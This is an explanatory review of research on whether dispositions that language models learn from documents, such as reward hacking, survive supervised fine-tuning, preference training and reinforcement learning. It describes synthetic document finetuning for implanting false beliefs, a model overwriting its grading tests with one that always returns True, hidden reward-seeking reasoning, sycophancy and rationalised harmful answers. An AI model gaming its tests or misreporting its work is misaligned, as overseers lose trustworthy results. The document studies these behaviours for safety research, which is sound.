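# Do dispositions that language models learn from documents survive later training?

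## How a model learns a disposition from documents, and what training follows

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn to do this from trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code. Their developers then train them in several further rounds to answer questions and follow instructions.

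Some of the text in the first round is about AI, from science fiction to research papers on how AI systems misbehave. A model can pick up a behaviour from such text even when the text only describes it. If enough articles report that a certain AI cheats on its tests, a model that plays the part of that AI may start to cheat. Such a tendency is called a document-learned disposition, which means the model acquired it from text about the behaviour, without seeing example conversations that show it. Developers almost always train the model further, so the practical question is how much of the disposition remains when they finish.

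### The stages of training

Few developers publish a full account of how they train a model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives one for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and the recipe is fairly typical.

Pretraining comes first and uses nearly all the data, in this case 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs and code. Training adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, to make each actual next token more probable given the tokens before it. In the notation of a survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the quantity to maximise is

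$$J_{\text{PT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{PT}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

where x is a document of T tokens from the corpus. Every token of every document counts, whatever the document is about. An article on a dishonest AI pulls on the parameters in just the same way as a cake recipe.

This stage produces a base model, which can continue any text plausibly and has no settled character of its own. If it is given the opening of a conversation between a user and an AI assistant, it writes what it predicts such an assistant would write. The character a model plays in this way is its persona. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for the spread of good and bad behaviours that a base model draws from when a prompt casts it as a particular persona. Documents about AI can shift that spread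 because they give the model evidence about what AI assistants do.

Midtraining keeps the same objective as pretraining but changes the data mix. Olmo 3 was midtrained on 100 billion tokens, which combined the best of the pretraining text with mathematics and code problems, question answering, and some examples of instructions and worked reasoning. Developers often lengthen the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) at around the same time. The boundary between pretraining and midtraining is partly conventional, and Tice and colleagues count both as pretraining in the broad sense.

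Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on prompts paired with responses and computes the loss only on the response tokens. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 trained on about 2.27 million such examples. Other models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the responses, so Olmo 3 was learning to imitate their answers. Only about 90,000 of the examples, or 4 per cent, come from safety datasets. The rest are mostly mathematics, code and instruction following.

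Preference training teaches a model from comparisons between responses. Ettinger and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes two responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Their 200,000 pairs each had a better response from a 32-billion-parameter model and a worse one from a model about a fiftieth of that size. The model learns from the contrast between the two. Continuing SFT on the better responses alone lowered a development model's average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The older alternative is to train a separate preference model on human or machine judgements and use its score as the reward in reinforcement learning.

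In capability RL, the last stage for Olmo 3, nobody supplies a target text. The model makes several attempts at each problem and a program scores them. For mathematics the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not; for code, the program runs test cases. What drives learning is how an attempt compares with the others at the same prompt. Its advantage is

$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)$$

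for attempt i out of G, where r is the reward. Training makes the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely. If every attempt earns the same reward there is nothing to learn, and Ettinger and colleagues discard the group. They used roughly 100,000 prompts in four areas (mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat), none of them devoted to safety. Since the model trains on its own output here, a behaviour that never turns up in its attempts gets neither reward nor penalty.

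This order is common but not fixed. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a flagship model for which the team trained five specialists with reinforcement learning, merged their weights, and did supervised fine-tuning last. The proportions vary less than the order. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) collects the totals for Olmo 3 and for SmolLM3, another open model, and the table lists them alongside those for two more models.

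| Model | Pretraining | Midtraining | Post-training | Post-training share of total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 8T tokens | 3.2T | 37.5B | 0.3% | *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93T | 150B (with long-context stage) | 45B | 0.7% | *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 15.1T | 1.9T | 330B (SFT only) | 1.9% | *K2-Horizon* |
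| Research model, 6.9B parameters | 500B | 50B | about 4B (SFT only) | 0.7% | Tice and colleagues |

Post-training accounts for a small fraction of every model's training tokens. It can still have a strong effect because all of it bears on how the assistant responds, while most of a pretraining corpus has nothing to do with assistants.

### Describing a behaviour and demonstrating it

Reward hacking means earning a high reward while violating the intent of the request. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where a model can exploit a flaw in the scoring program to earn the reward without doing the task.

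One of two ways to put reward hacking into training data is to show examples of it. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, includes a transcript in which a model is given a small programming problem and can see the code that will grade its answer. In its scratchpad, the model writes that nothing stops a submission from overwriting the test function, and it plans to do so. Its submission includes a replacement test that always returns "True". Running SFT on a thousand such transcripts would be training by demonstration.

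The other way is to describe the behavior. Hu and colleagues at Anthropic generated documents based on the statement that Claude "will ALWAYS reward hack when given the chance". The documents discuss cheating as a news story or research paper would, without demonstrating it.

The model in the transcript above was trained on the descriptions alone, then given a light round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of its answers. It attempted such blatant cheating in only 0.09 per cent of cases, against 0.02 per cent for a model without the documents. On office-style tasks with some temptation to cut corners, where the cheating was milder, the documents raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent in the largest model of one series. Documents in which Claude never reward hacks lowered it to 3.5 per cent. In the next-largest model of the series, the pro-hacking documents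 produced no increase, and the team could not say why.

For a sentence about Claude in its training documents to lead a model to cheat, the model has to apply a fact that appears nowhere in the current conversation. This is an instance of out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines the term as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning is absent from the context window. Evans gives the example of a model that, without any intermediate steps, names the winner of the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born.

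Berglund and colleagues introduced the idea in *Taken out of context* (2023) and clearly illustrated it with an experiment. They trained models on descriptions of made-up chatbots, such as "the Pangolin chatbot responds in German to all questions". Then they asked a question in English, prompted the model to answer as Pangolin, and checked whether it replied in German. The training set held no examples of Pangolin's replies, and the prompt contained no instruction about language. A version of GPT-3 without this training succeeded 2 per cent of the time. Among models that had the training, larger ones were more accurate.

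Meinke and Evans, in *Tell, don't show* (2023), distinguish two times when a model can reason from a fact it has learned. It can work out the consequence during training, or it can store the fact and reason from it silently when asked a question. Neither leaves a written chain of thought to inspect, so they regard this route to bad behaviour as riskier than one where the model writes out its reasoning.

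### Synthetic document finetuning

Ordinary corpora are poor material for studying this because nobody controls what they contain, so researchers write the documents themselves or have a language model write them. The standard procedure is synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) describe in full in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. One of their test claims was that cakes bake best at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F.

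1. The researchers write a "universe context", a detailed account of a fictional world in which the claim is true, with background and consequences.
2. They boil this down to a list of key facts. For the pro-hacking documents Hu and colleagues had seven, including that Anthropic's training environments are easy to exploit.
3. For each key fact, a language model brainstorms types of document that might naturally mention it, such as news articles, textbooks or academic papers.
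4. It expands each type into specific ideas for documents.
5. It writes several full documents for each idea.
6. It criticises and revises each one, for realism and for consistency with the universe context.
7. The researchers train the target model on the results by next-token prediction, as if they were extra pretraining data.

Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step made a large difference. They later traced most of that difference to a bug that kept the universe context from the model writing the first drafts. With the bug fixed, revision helps modestly.

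A typical run uses 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that models usually adopt a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports experiments with 10,000 per fact. Varying the documents had little effect on whether a model repeated the claim when asked directly, but a large effect on whether it used the claim in distantly related contexts, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Attributing the claim to famous or invented institutions made no difference.

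A model trained only on synthetic documents tends to bring their subject into unrelated answers. For example, its advice on a career in healthcare policy might mention the drug whose approval history the researchers had falsified. Slocum and colleagues counter this by mixing in an equal number of ordinary web documents. They also begin every synthetic document with a fixed tag and exclude the tag from the loss. The model then learns the content but associates bringing it up with the tag.

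SDF is a way to implant beliefs. Here, a model believes a claim if it behaves consistently with that claim across many contexts. Slocum and colleagues also measure "belief depth", how closely an implanted claim resembles ordinary knowledge. When the claim is about the model's own conduct, behaving consistently with it amounts to having the disposition it describes. The same procedure can therefore implant a false belief about cakes or a tendency to cheat.

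When the documents are added during training matters a great deal for the question of survival. Wang and colleagues and Slocum and colleagues mostly trained finished assistants, with no later training that could weaken the effect. Hu and colleagues added theirs at the end of pretraining and then post-trained the models. They used 92 million tokens of anti-hacking text and 150 million of pro-hacking text, each repeated three times. Tice and colleagues spread synthetic documents through the whole of pretraining and midtraining. These made up about 1 per cent of the tokens, or some 5.5 billion, which is more than in the entire supervised fine-tuning that followed. Both studies used a lot of text, and Hu and colleagues say that the volume of their documents, and their concentration at the end of pretraining, made the effects artificially strong.

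### Two reasons to ask

Developers want a model's good values to last. If documents describing an honest, careful AI could shape a model before post-training starts, the later stages would have less to correct and might generalise better. Developers are already trying this. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published work on "model spec midtraining", in which a model learns the content of its model spec, the document that sets out how it should behave, before it goes through alignment training.

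Defenders have the opposite worry, that a bad disposition will last. An attacker might plant documents in the web text that developers collect, a threat studied in separate experiments on data poisoning. A model might also learn a bad disposition without any attacker. A broad filter that Tice and colleagues built for text about AI and about sinister non-human minds flagged 9.3 per cent of their pretraining data. If enough of that text depicts AI systems as deceitful, a model may come to play its own persona that way, an outcome known as self-fulfilling misalignment.

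To test whether a good or bad disposition survives, researchers train one model on the documents and a control model without them, give both the same post-training, and compare them. Hu and colleagues and Tice and colleagues each tested both kinds of disposition. Before any post-training, Tice and colleagues' base model chose the misaligned action in 45 per cent of test scenarios. The figure was 51 per cent for the model trained with added documents about misbehaving AIs, and 9 per cent for the one trained with documents about well-behaved AIs.

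Findings about good dispositions do not carry over to bad ones, or vice versa, because post-training normally aims to produce a helpful and honest assistant. Where it addresses conduct, it reinforces good dispositions learned from documents and counteracts bad ones. A good disposition that survives may therefore owe part of its strength to post-training, while a bad one has survived despite it.

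## What it means for a disposition to survive

If a model trained on documents still cheats more often than its control after post-training, something has clearly survived. Other outcomes are harder to classify. The model may cheat no more than the control but still answer, when asked, that it cheats. Or it may stop cheating, then start again after a developer fine-tunes it on harmless data. At least five things can survive, and a model can keep some of them while losing others.

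### Five things that can last

The most obvious thing that can survive is the behaviour itself. It has survived if the post-trained model acts as the documents describe more often than the control does, on ordinary tasks that do not mention the behaviour. Hu and colleagues used office-style tasks that come close to this. In one, the model writes a persuasive review of a phone, and a classifier checks whether the review exaggerates the phone's features or plays down reported faults.

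A model can still know about a disposition, and approve of it, after it stops acting on it. Researchers test for knowledge and approval with direct questions, such as what Claude does when it could cheat and whether that is acceptable. A model that answers these questions well may still behave differently. In early experiments for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), models trained on synthetic documents reliably stated the intended belief about which behaviours earn reward, but often didn't act on it when given a task. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a similar gap. Documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis shifted a model's sentiment on questions about those subjects, but not its behaviour on downstream tasks. Neither gap came from later training, so a researcher who first tested such a model after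 post-training could wrongly conclude that it had lost a behaviour it never had.

A disposition may also survive only in some contexts. Pairs of prompts that differ only in a cue from the training data can test for this. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to "How do I make a quick buck?", but 4.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the question was about making a quick buck in the maritime industry. The recipes demonstrated the bad behaviour rather than describing it, so the result does not establish that dispositions learned from descriptions also depend on context. There is a hint that they can. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* dropped the fixed tag that Slocum and colleagues recommend, because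 the tag partly suppresses the knowledge in prompts that lack it.

Reversion is the return of a disposition that post-training had suppressed. To test for it, researchers take a model and a control that behave alike, fine-tune both on data unrelated to the disposition, and check whether their behaviour diverges. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found a general tendency of this kind, which they call elasticity. When they fine-tuned aligned models further, the effects of alignment faded quickly at first, then much more slowly as the models neared their pretraining behaviour. The tendency was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. They studied behaviour learned from pretraining as a whole and did not plant any documents.

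Finally, documents can steer later learning, an effect that shows only in what the model picks up from its next round of training. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents in which reward hackers prefer consequentialist answers to ethical questions (answers that judge an act by its results). It then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to hack, and the model's ethical reasoning became markedly more consequentialist. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning had this effect alone. The content of the later training distinguishes this from reversion. If fine-tuning on unrelated text, such as cake recipes, had produced the same change, it would count as reversion.

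### Calculating retention

For the behaviour itself, the natural measure is retention, the share of the documents' effect that remains after post-training:

$$R = \frac{d_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{after}}}{d_{\text{before}} - c_{\text{before}}}$$

Here d is the rate of the behaviour in the document-trained model and c is the rate in the control, each measured before and after post-training. Suppose the document-trained model cheats on 40 per cent of tasks before post-training and the control on 10 per cent, an effect of 30 percentage points. After post-training, the rates are 15 and 9 per cent, an effect of 6 points. Retention is 6/30, or 20 per cent. These figures and all those in the table are invented. The table lists the document-trained model's rate first and the control's second.

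| Situation | Before | After | Calculated retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 40, 10 | 15, 9 | 6/30 = 20% |
| Same models, no control | 40 | 15 | 15/40 = 38% |
| Same models, but the prompt used before post-training halves all cheating | 20, 5 | 15, 9 | 6/15 = 40% |
| Rates close to zero afterwards | 40, 10 | 4, 1 | 3/30 = 10% |
| Rates close to 100 afterwards | 60, 40 | 99, 98 | 1/20 = 5% |
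| Tiny effect to begin with | 11, 10 | 13, 10 | 3/1 = 300% |

Leaving out the control nearly doubles the figure in the worked example, because some of the remaining cheating would occur in any model. The baseline also varies with the kind of post-training. Hu and colleagues found that rates of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) differed substantially across kinds, whatever documents the models had seen.

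The choice of control matters too. Training on synthetic documents made Hu and colleagues' models somewhat less capable, which could alter their behaviour whatever the documents were about. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, guard against this by training the control on the same number of tokens of unrelated text. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the team midtrained one copy of a model on stories of well-behaved AIs, a second on stories of misbehaving AIs, and a third on neither. In chat tests after post-training, the first two models both had alignment scores at least as high as the third's. Without the second model, the team might have concluded that good behaviour had carried over from the documents. One possible explanation they offer is that any text about AI alignment makes the subject more salient to the model.

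Rates near zero are hard to measure because there are so few cases to count. At the 0.09 per cent rate of test overwriting in Hu and colleagues' pro-hacking model, a thousand trials would produce less than one attempt on average, and about four times in ten they would produce none. When realistic post-training brings such a rate to zero or within error of it, we can tell that the behaviour is rare, but not what share of the original effect remains. Measuring retention by subtraction can also understate what is left. In the fourth row of the table, retention is only 10 per cent, yet the document-trained model still cheats four times as often as the control.

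The same thing happens at the top of the scale. In Jose and Stastny's main experiment, runs that learned to hack ended up hacking nearly 100 per cent of the time, with or without prior training on documents that presented hacking favourably. The documents affected how quickly runs learned to hack, which the final rate doesn't measure. With the documents, nearly every run was hacking within 10 to 15 steps.

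Prompts often have to change between the two measurements because a base model has not yet learned to follow instructions. Hu and colleagues first tested their base model with a few-shot prompt, which puts several completed examples, all benign in this case, before the real task. If these examples reduce cheating before post-training, the denominator shrinks and retention looks too high, as in the table's third row. Their format-only reinforcement learning can avoid this problem because it changes little in the model besides format, so the same prompts can be used before and after realistic post-training.

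The choice of questions also matters, because the same models could show sizeable retention or none depending on how closely the test resembles the training documents. OpenAI's team tested its three models on the questions used to generate the training stories and found clear differences in the expected order. The differences were smaller on questions drawn from an AI safety textbook. In most chat tests, the models trained on good and bad stories scored about the same, and in tests where the models acted as agents, the average scores of all three were indistinguishable.

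Even a careful retention figure cannot detect reversion, because the gap has closed when post-training ends and reopens only later. The figure may also be undefined for steering, because it is a ratio to the effect before post-training, which can be zero.

### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues use three measures of belief depth. They put 24 false claims into Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from plausible news (Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group) to the absurd (gravity following an inverse cube law). They inserted each claim with SDF, with a persuasive system prompt (instructions that the model reads before the conversation starts), and with mechanistic editing, which directly alters the parameters that link a subject to a fact. For the system prompt, they chose the best of 20 candidates for each claim, and for the editing, they used a leading technique called AlphaEdit.

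Their first measure, generality, is whether the model applies the claim when nobody mentions it. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F might have to write software for a smart oven or describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen. SDF and prompting both succeeded on most claims. Mechanistic editing largely failed, and the edited models often got one consequence of the claim right without forming a coherent picture.

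Robustness is whether the model keeps to the claim when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against it over four turns. Prompted and edited models often gave way. SDF models mostly held firm, and some tried to persuade the opposing model. Longer reasoning, tested in a different model, made little difference. The exceptions were the most implausible claims. The model trained on inverse-cube gravity used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* found that special training to accept facts from a prompt worked better than ordinary prompting, but the beliefs still gave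 way to push-back over several turns, so this training does not close the gap with SDF either.

The remaining measure uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations and sorts statements into true and false. Probes trained on general knowledge classified most claims implanted by SDF or prompting as true. A stricter probe, trained on a mixture of true and false statements, some natural and some implanted, classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. It missed every SDF claim about events after the model's training data ended, and three of five about events shortly before. Detecting a falsehood this way does not prove that the model disbelieves it, since the probe may have picked up quirks of the synthetic documents, such as their frequent use of words for surprise.

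A belief can pass all of these tests and still disappear in training, because none of the tests changes the model's parameters. In a debate, the opponent's arguments are just more input. The test estimates

$$P_\theta(y \mid a, q)$$

which is the probability that the model gives the implanted answer y to question q after reading arguments a. Further training instead replaces θ with

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

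where L is the loss on the new data and η sets the size of the step. What counts afterwards is P_θ′(y | q). The update does not depend on whether the new data contain a good argument, or any argument. If a different answer lowers the loss, the parameters move towards it, and a model with a ready reply to every objection can lose the belief anyway. Conversely, a belief that collapses in debate might last through training that never bears on it.

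In a side experiment, Slocum and colleagues found that a rank-one adapter, about the smallest change their fine-tuning method allows, was enough to implant beliefs strongly if they made ten passes through the documents instead of one. Perhaps such a small change would be easy to erase, but they did not test that. They also caution that they worked with isolated facts, whereas many safety applications would need beliefs about values.

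Jose and Stastny did continue training a model whose belief had passed such tests. Their documents presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to find flaws in training environments. The model then spoke well of hacking, applied the idea in related contexts and defended it in debate, so it passed the behavioural tests of depth (they did not use probes). They wanted to keep it from becoming broadly misaligned once reinforcement learning taught it to hack. Instead, it became more misaligned than models without the documents, while still endorsing the idea when asked. A prompt during training that called hacking acceptable did prevent the misalignment, even though prompts produce shallower beliefs than documents by Slocum and colleagues' tests.

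### Two hard cases

Baines and colleagues produced a model that still recites and endorses its charter while acting against it. On the definitions above, knowledge and approval have survived and the behaviour has not, but that leaves open whether the knowledge still has any effect. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) present evidence in *It's Just a Small Weapon* that it might. They taught the model gpt-oss-20b a set of rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm, using synthetic documents followed by SFT and reinforcement learning. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems.

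By the end it answered such requests about as often as a version that had never learned the rules. But before 92 per cent of its harmful answers it argued that the rules did not apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon", compared with 34 per cent for the other version. Forgetting does not explain the lapse, since putting the rules back in the prompt, or starting the model's reasoning with a reminder of them, did not bring the rate close to its old level. So the behaviour is gone from these prompts, but knowledge of the rules persists and appears to shape the model's excuses. This persistence cannot be attributed to the documents alone, because the model also learned the rules from example conversations and from rewards. And since the later training penalised harmful answers to plainly worded requests, a test that used only plain wording could easily miss the change in behaviour.

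The other case is a model that seems clean until later training brings the behaviour back. This could have any of three explanations, and the order of testing matters because fine-tuning changes the model. The first test is to try prompts that resemble the original training data, leaving the parameters unchanged. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, then trained them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could look aligned on standard questions but still give misaligned answers when a prompt contained cues from the coding data. Such a model still had the behaviour after the later training, and prompts alone were enough to reveal it.

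If cues do not bring out the behaviour, the next step is to fine-tune the model and its control on unrelated data. If the two behave differently after this training, that is reversion. If they differ only after training that bears on the behaviour, the documents have influenced later learning. This seems to have happened when reward seeking reappeared in Hu and colleagues' models under reinforcement learning that encouraged hacking. Their models trained without the documents also began to hack, so only the difference between the two can be attributed to the documents.

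## Survival through supervised fine-tuning and preference training

Two of the teams already mentioned measured a document-learned disposition before and after realistic post-training, and both used a control. Hu and colleagues (January 2025) tried supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning against a preference model, and found only weak traces of the documents afterwards. A year later, Tice and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, and about four-fifths of the documents' effect remained on the fairest comparison their figures allow.

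The teams used different amounts of text, added it at different stages, tested different behaviours and differed in the content of their post-training. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

### Reward-hacking documents in Claude Haiku

Hu and colleagues started from base models, including one for Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the documents. Both sets of documents mention rewards, reinforcement learning and hacking about equally often, so any difference between the resulting models should come from the documents' claims, not their vocabulary. The pro-hacking set was larger, but this probably matters little, because most of the change in behaviour came within the first 59 million tokens of training.

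Before post-training, the Haiku control hacked on 4.1 per cent of the office-style tasks. The pro-hacking documents raised this to 7.2 per cent, and the anti-hacking documents lowered it to 2.9 per cent. The models' private reasoning changed more. The team gave each model a scratchpad and said it was hidden from oversight. In it, the control reasoned about maximising its reward in 0.1 per cent of cases, and the pro-hacking model did so in 4.5 per cent.

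The anti-hacking documents made hacking rarer in the largest model of the other series, but they also raised its rate of reasoning about reward from 0.5 to 2.2 per cent. The team thinks this happened because some of the documents present following the user's intent as the best way to maximise reward. A model could learn from them both to behave well and to care about reward.

The team then gave copies of the Haiku models different kinds of post-training, with format-only reinforcement learning as the baseline. Realistic alternatives included supervised fine-tuning on conversations between a human and an assistant, and reinforcement learning towards helpful, honest and harmless answers (HHH RL), with a preference model supplying the reward. The team ran HHH RL directly on the base models, without supervised fine-tuning first, to isolate its effect.

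They also tested political sycophancy. A user describes their own politics and then asks a political question with two possible answers, and the researchers measure how far the model leans towards the answer the user would like. The table compares document-trained models with the control after each kind of post-training.

| Behaviour | Format-only RL | Supervised fine-tuning | HHH RL |
|---|---|---|---|
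| Attempts to overwrite the tests | 0.09% with pro-hacking documents, 0.02% in control | Zero or within error of it | Zero or within error of it |
| Deception on office-style tasks | Higher with pro-hacking documents | No increase | No increase, except in one variant |
| Reward hacking on office-style tasks | Higher with pro-hacking documents, lower with anti-hacking | Slightly higher with pro-hacking documents, no effect from anti-hacking | Slightly higher with pro-hacking documents, lower with anti-hacking |
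| Reasoning about reward | Higher with both sets, especially pro-hacking | Higher by less than 1 point | Higher, but by less than 1 point with a hidden scratchpad |
| Political sycophancy | Higher with pro-hacking documents, lower with anti-hacking | No significant effect with the production data | Some effect in every variant |

The one exception on deception was the "open scratchpad" variant of HHH RL, where the rate of deceptive reasoning was 1.5 per cent in the pro-hacking model and 0.1 per cent in the control.

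Realistic post-training removed the most alarming behaviour and left some of the milder kind, though how much is hard to say. Before post-training, the documents had raised Haiku's rate of reward hacking by 3.1 points or lowered it by 1.2 points. If a third of each effect had survived, the remaining differences would have been about 1 point and 0.4 points. The tests are too coarse to detect differences that small, since some of the criteria for a hack (such as pretentious wording in a description of an artwork) also match honest answers. The team warns that some of the remaining differences may not be statistically significant.

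The sycophancy results are a little firmer because a second test supports them. When the models had to answer without a scratchpad, the anti-hacking documents still reduced sycophancy after every variant of HHH RL, and the pro-hacking documents still increased it after the standard variant. After supervised fine-tuning, the team saw no effect from either set.

Commercial models normally go through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues applied only one or the other, and they expect the full sequence to remove more of the learned dispositions. Their results are therefore probably an upper bound on how much would survive in a similar production model, at least at this dose of documents.

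### One per cent of the pretraining data

Tice and colleagues trained four main versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, which let them choose the training data from the start. The control was trained on an ordinary web corpus, and another version on the same corpus with nearly all text about AI filtered out. The remaining two were trained on the ordinary corpus plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, which portrayed AIs behaving well in one case and badly in the other.

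The test consists of 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned action to choose between. In one, the model is designing its successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' specification, or make a successor that appears to follow the specification but is loyal to the model's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from blog posts, podcast transcripts and a textbook on AI safety.

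For each of the 2,671 questions that came from articles and podcasts, the team generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and chooses well, and about as many in which it chooses badly. The documents include research papers, news stories and film synopses, and they explain why the AI rejected the alternative. The team generated no documents for the 1,503 textbook questions, so these test whether the disposition extends to situations the documents don't cover.

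The well-behaved documents cut the base model's rate of misaligned choices on the textbook questions from 40 to 6 per cent, almost as large a fall as on the article questions. The badly behaved documents raised the rate slightly on the article questions and had no effect on the textbook questions.

All four models then went through the same post-training, which followed the Olmo 3 recipe without its reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning used 2.15 million conversations, repeated twice, totaling about 4 billion tokens. DPO used about 270,000 pairs of responses. About 150,000 of the conversations and 26,000 of the pairs concerned safety.

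In the paper's main comparison, the system prompt describes the model as "a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant". With that prompt, the post-trained control chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, and the model trained on well-behaved documents did so 9 per cent of the time. Comparing these figures with the 45 and 9 per cent from before post-training would be misleading, because the prompt itself discourages misaligned choices, whereas the base models were told only that they were an artificial intelligence. The closest match after post-training is the system prompt "You are an AI assistant", so the next table uses the appendix's separate results for that prompt, all on the article questions.

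| Model | Misaligned choices before | Misaligned choices after | Effect before | Effect after | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 44.7% | 41.0% | | | |
| Well-behaved AI documents | 9.2% | 12.4% | −35.5 points | −28.6 points | 81% |
| AI text filtered out | 30.9% | 31.4% | −13.8 points | −9.6 points | 70% |
| Badly behaved AI documents | 50.8% | 26.8% | +6.1 points | −14.2 points | Effect reversed |

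By the same calculation, 87 per cent of the effect of the well-behaved documents survived on the textbook questions. On the article questions, retention was lower with other system prompts, at 68 per cent with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt and 61 per cent with no description of the model.

This post-training was a weaker test than it sounds. It moved the control only from 44.7 to 41.0 per cent, so its 4 billion tokens taught the model little about these choices. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether the documents' effect fades during training on other things. Post-training meant to change the model's behaviour in such scenarios would also have changed the control, and might have reduced the documents' additional effect.

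The appendix includes Olmo 3 7B for comparison. With the same "AI assistant" prompt, Olmo 3 chose the misaligned action 13.6 per cent of the time, close to the 12.4 per cent of the model trained on well-behaved documents, though Olmo 3 had none of those documents. Olmo 3 saw about twelve times as much pretraining text and differs in other ways too, so we can't tell which difference is responsible. But this is a hint that a developer with a full training pipeline might benefit much less from the documents than the 29-point gap suggests.

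The control also had a stronger tendency than the other models to pick an option by its position. The team asked every question in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50 per cent, whatever its preferences. Position bias therefore pulls a score towards 50, which may have made the control look more misaligned than it was and widened the gap.

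Each version of the model was trained only once, because a run takes around 20,000 GPU hours, or about $35,000. The variation between runs on identical data is therefore unknown. The published error bars reflect only the eight ways of wording and ordering a question. If those eight are treated as independent, the 81 per cent figure is uncertain by about 8 points either way. The team acknowledges that choosing between two written options is a simple test. It measures what a model is inclined to pick, and a model of this size could not carry out a complicated misaligned plan.

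The dose was perhaps larger than necessary. Checkpoints from midtraining show that the models typically reached their final rates of misaligned choices early in that stage, so less text might have done the same job. (Models that received the documents only in the last stages of base training are a separate comparison.)

Some effects of the documents lasted better than others. In a test of personality traits, the base model trained on documents showing good behavior scored lower than the control on Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of the difference.

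### Why did the bad documents help?

The last row of the retention table shows an unexpected reversal. Documents about badly behaved AIs made the base model slightly worse than the control, but after both models received the same post-training, it was much better than the control (26.8 against 41.0 per cent, where lower is better). The same reversal appears on the textbook questions and under every system prompt.

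Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. The idea comes from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), in which Li, Chen and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They then scored the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100, using a standard set of prompts called ToxiGen.

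A base model whose training data was 10 per cent 4chan scored 49.5, against 41.4 for one trained on clean text. DPO reversed the order, with the 4chan model scoring 27.5 and the clean one 38.9. Supervised fine-tuning alone also reversed it, but by far less, with scores of 37.6 and 39.3.

This may happen because a neural network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. A rare concept tends to share its direction with others, so suppressing it damages them too. With more examples, the concept gets a direction that overlaps less with others. Li and colleagues first showed this in a tiny model with artificial data. In the larger models, they trained linear probes to recognise toxic text from the activations of each attention head (one of the small components that move information between tokens). The probes were about one percentage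 point more accurate on average in the model trained with 4chan data, and the improvement was greatest for the heads whose probes were already the most accurate.

The case for this mechanism is stronger for toxicity than for misalignment. 4chan posts demonstrate toxic language, whereas Tice and colleagues used documents that mostly describe what an AI did. A cleaner representation of a concept also helps only if post-training pushes against that concept, and their post-training barely changed the control model's choices in these scenarios.

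The model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs had already become much less misaligned in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, before any post-training and while it was still being trained on new documents of that kind. Tice and colleagues looked for a misconfiguration that would explain the drop and found no obvious one.

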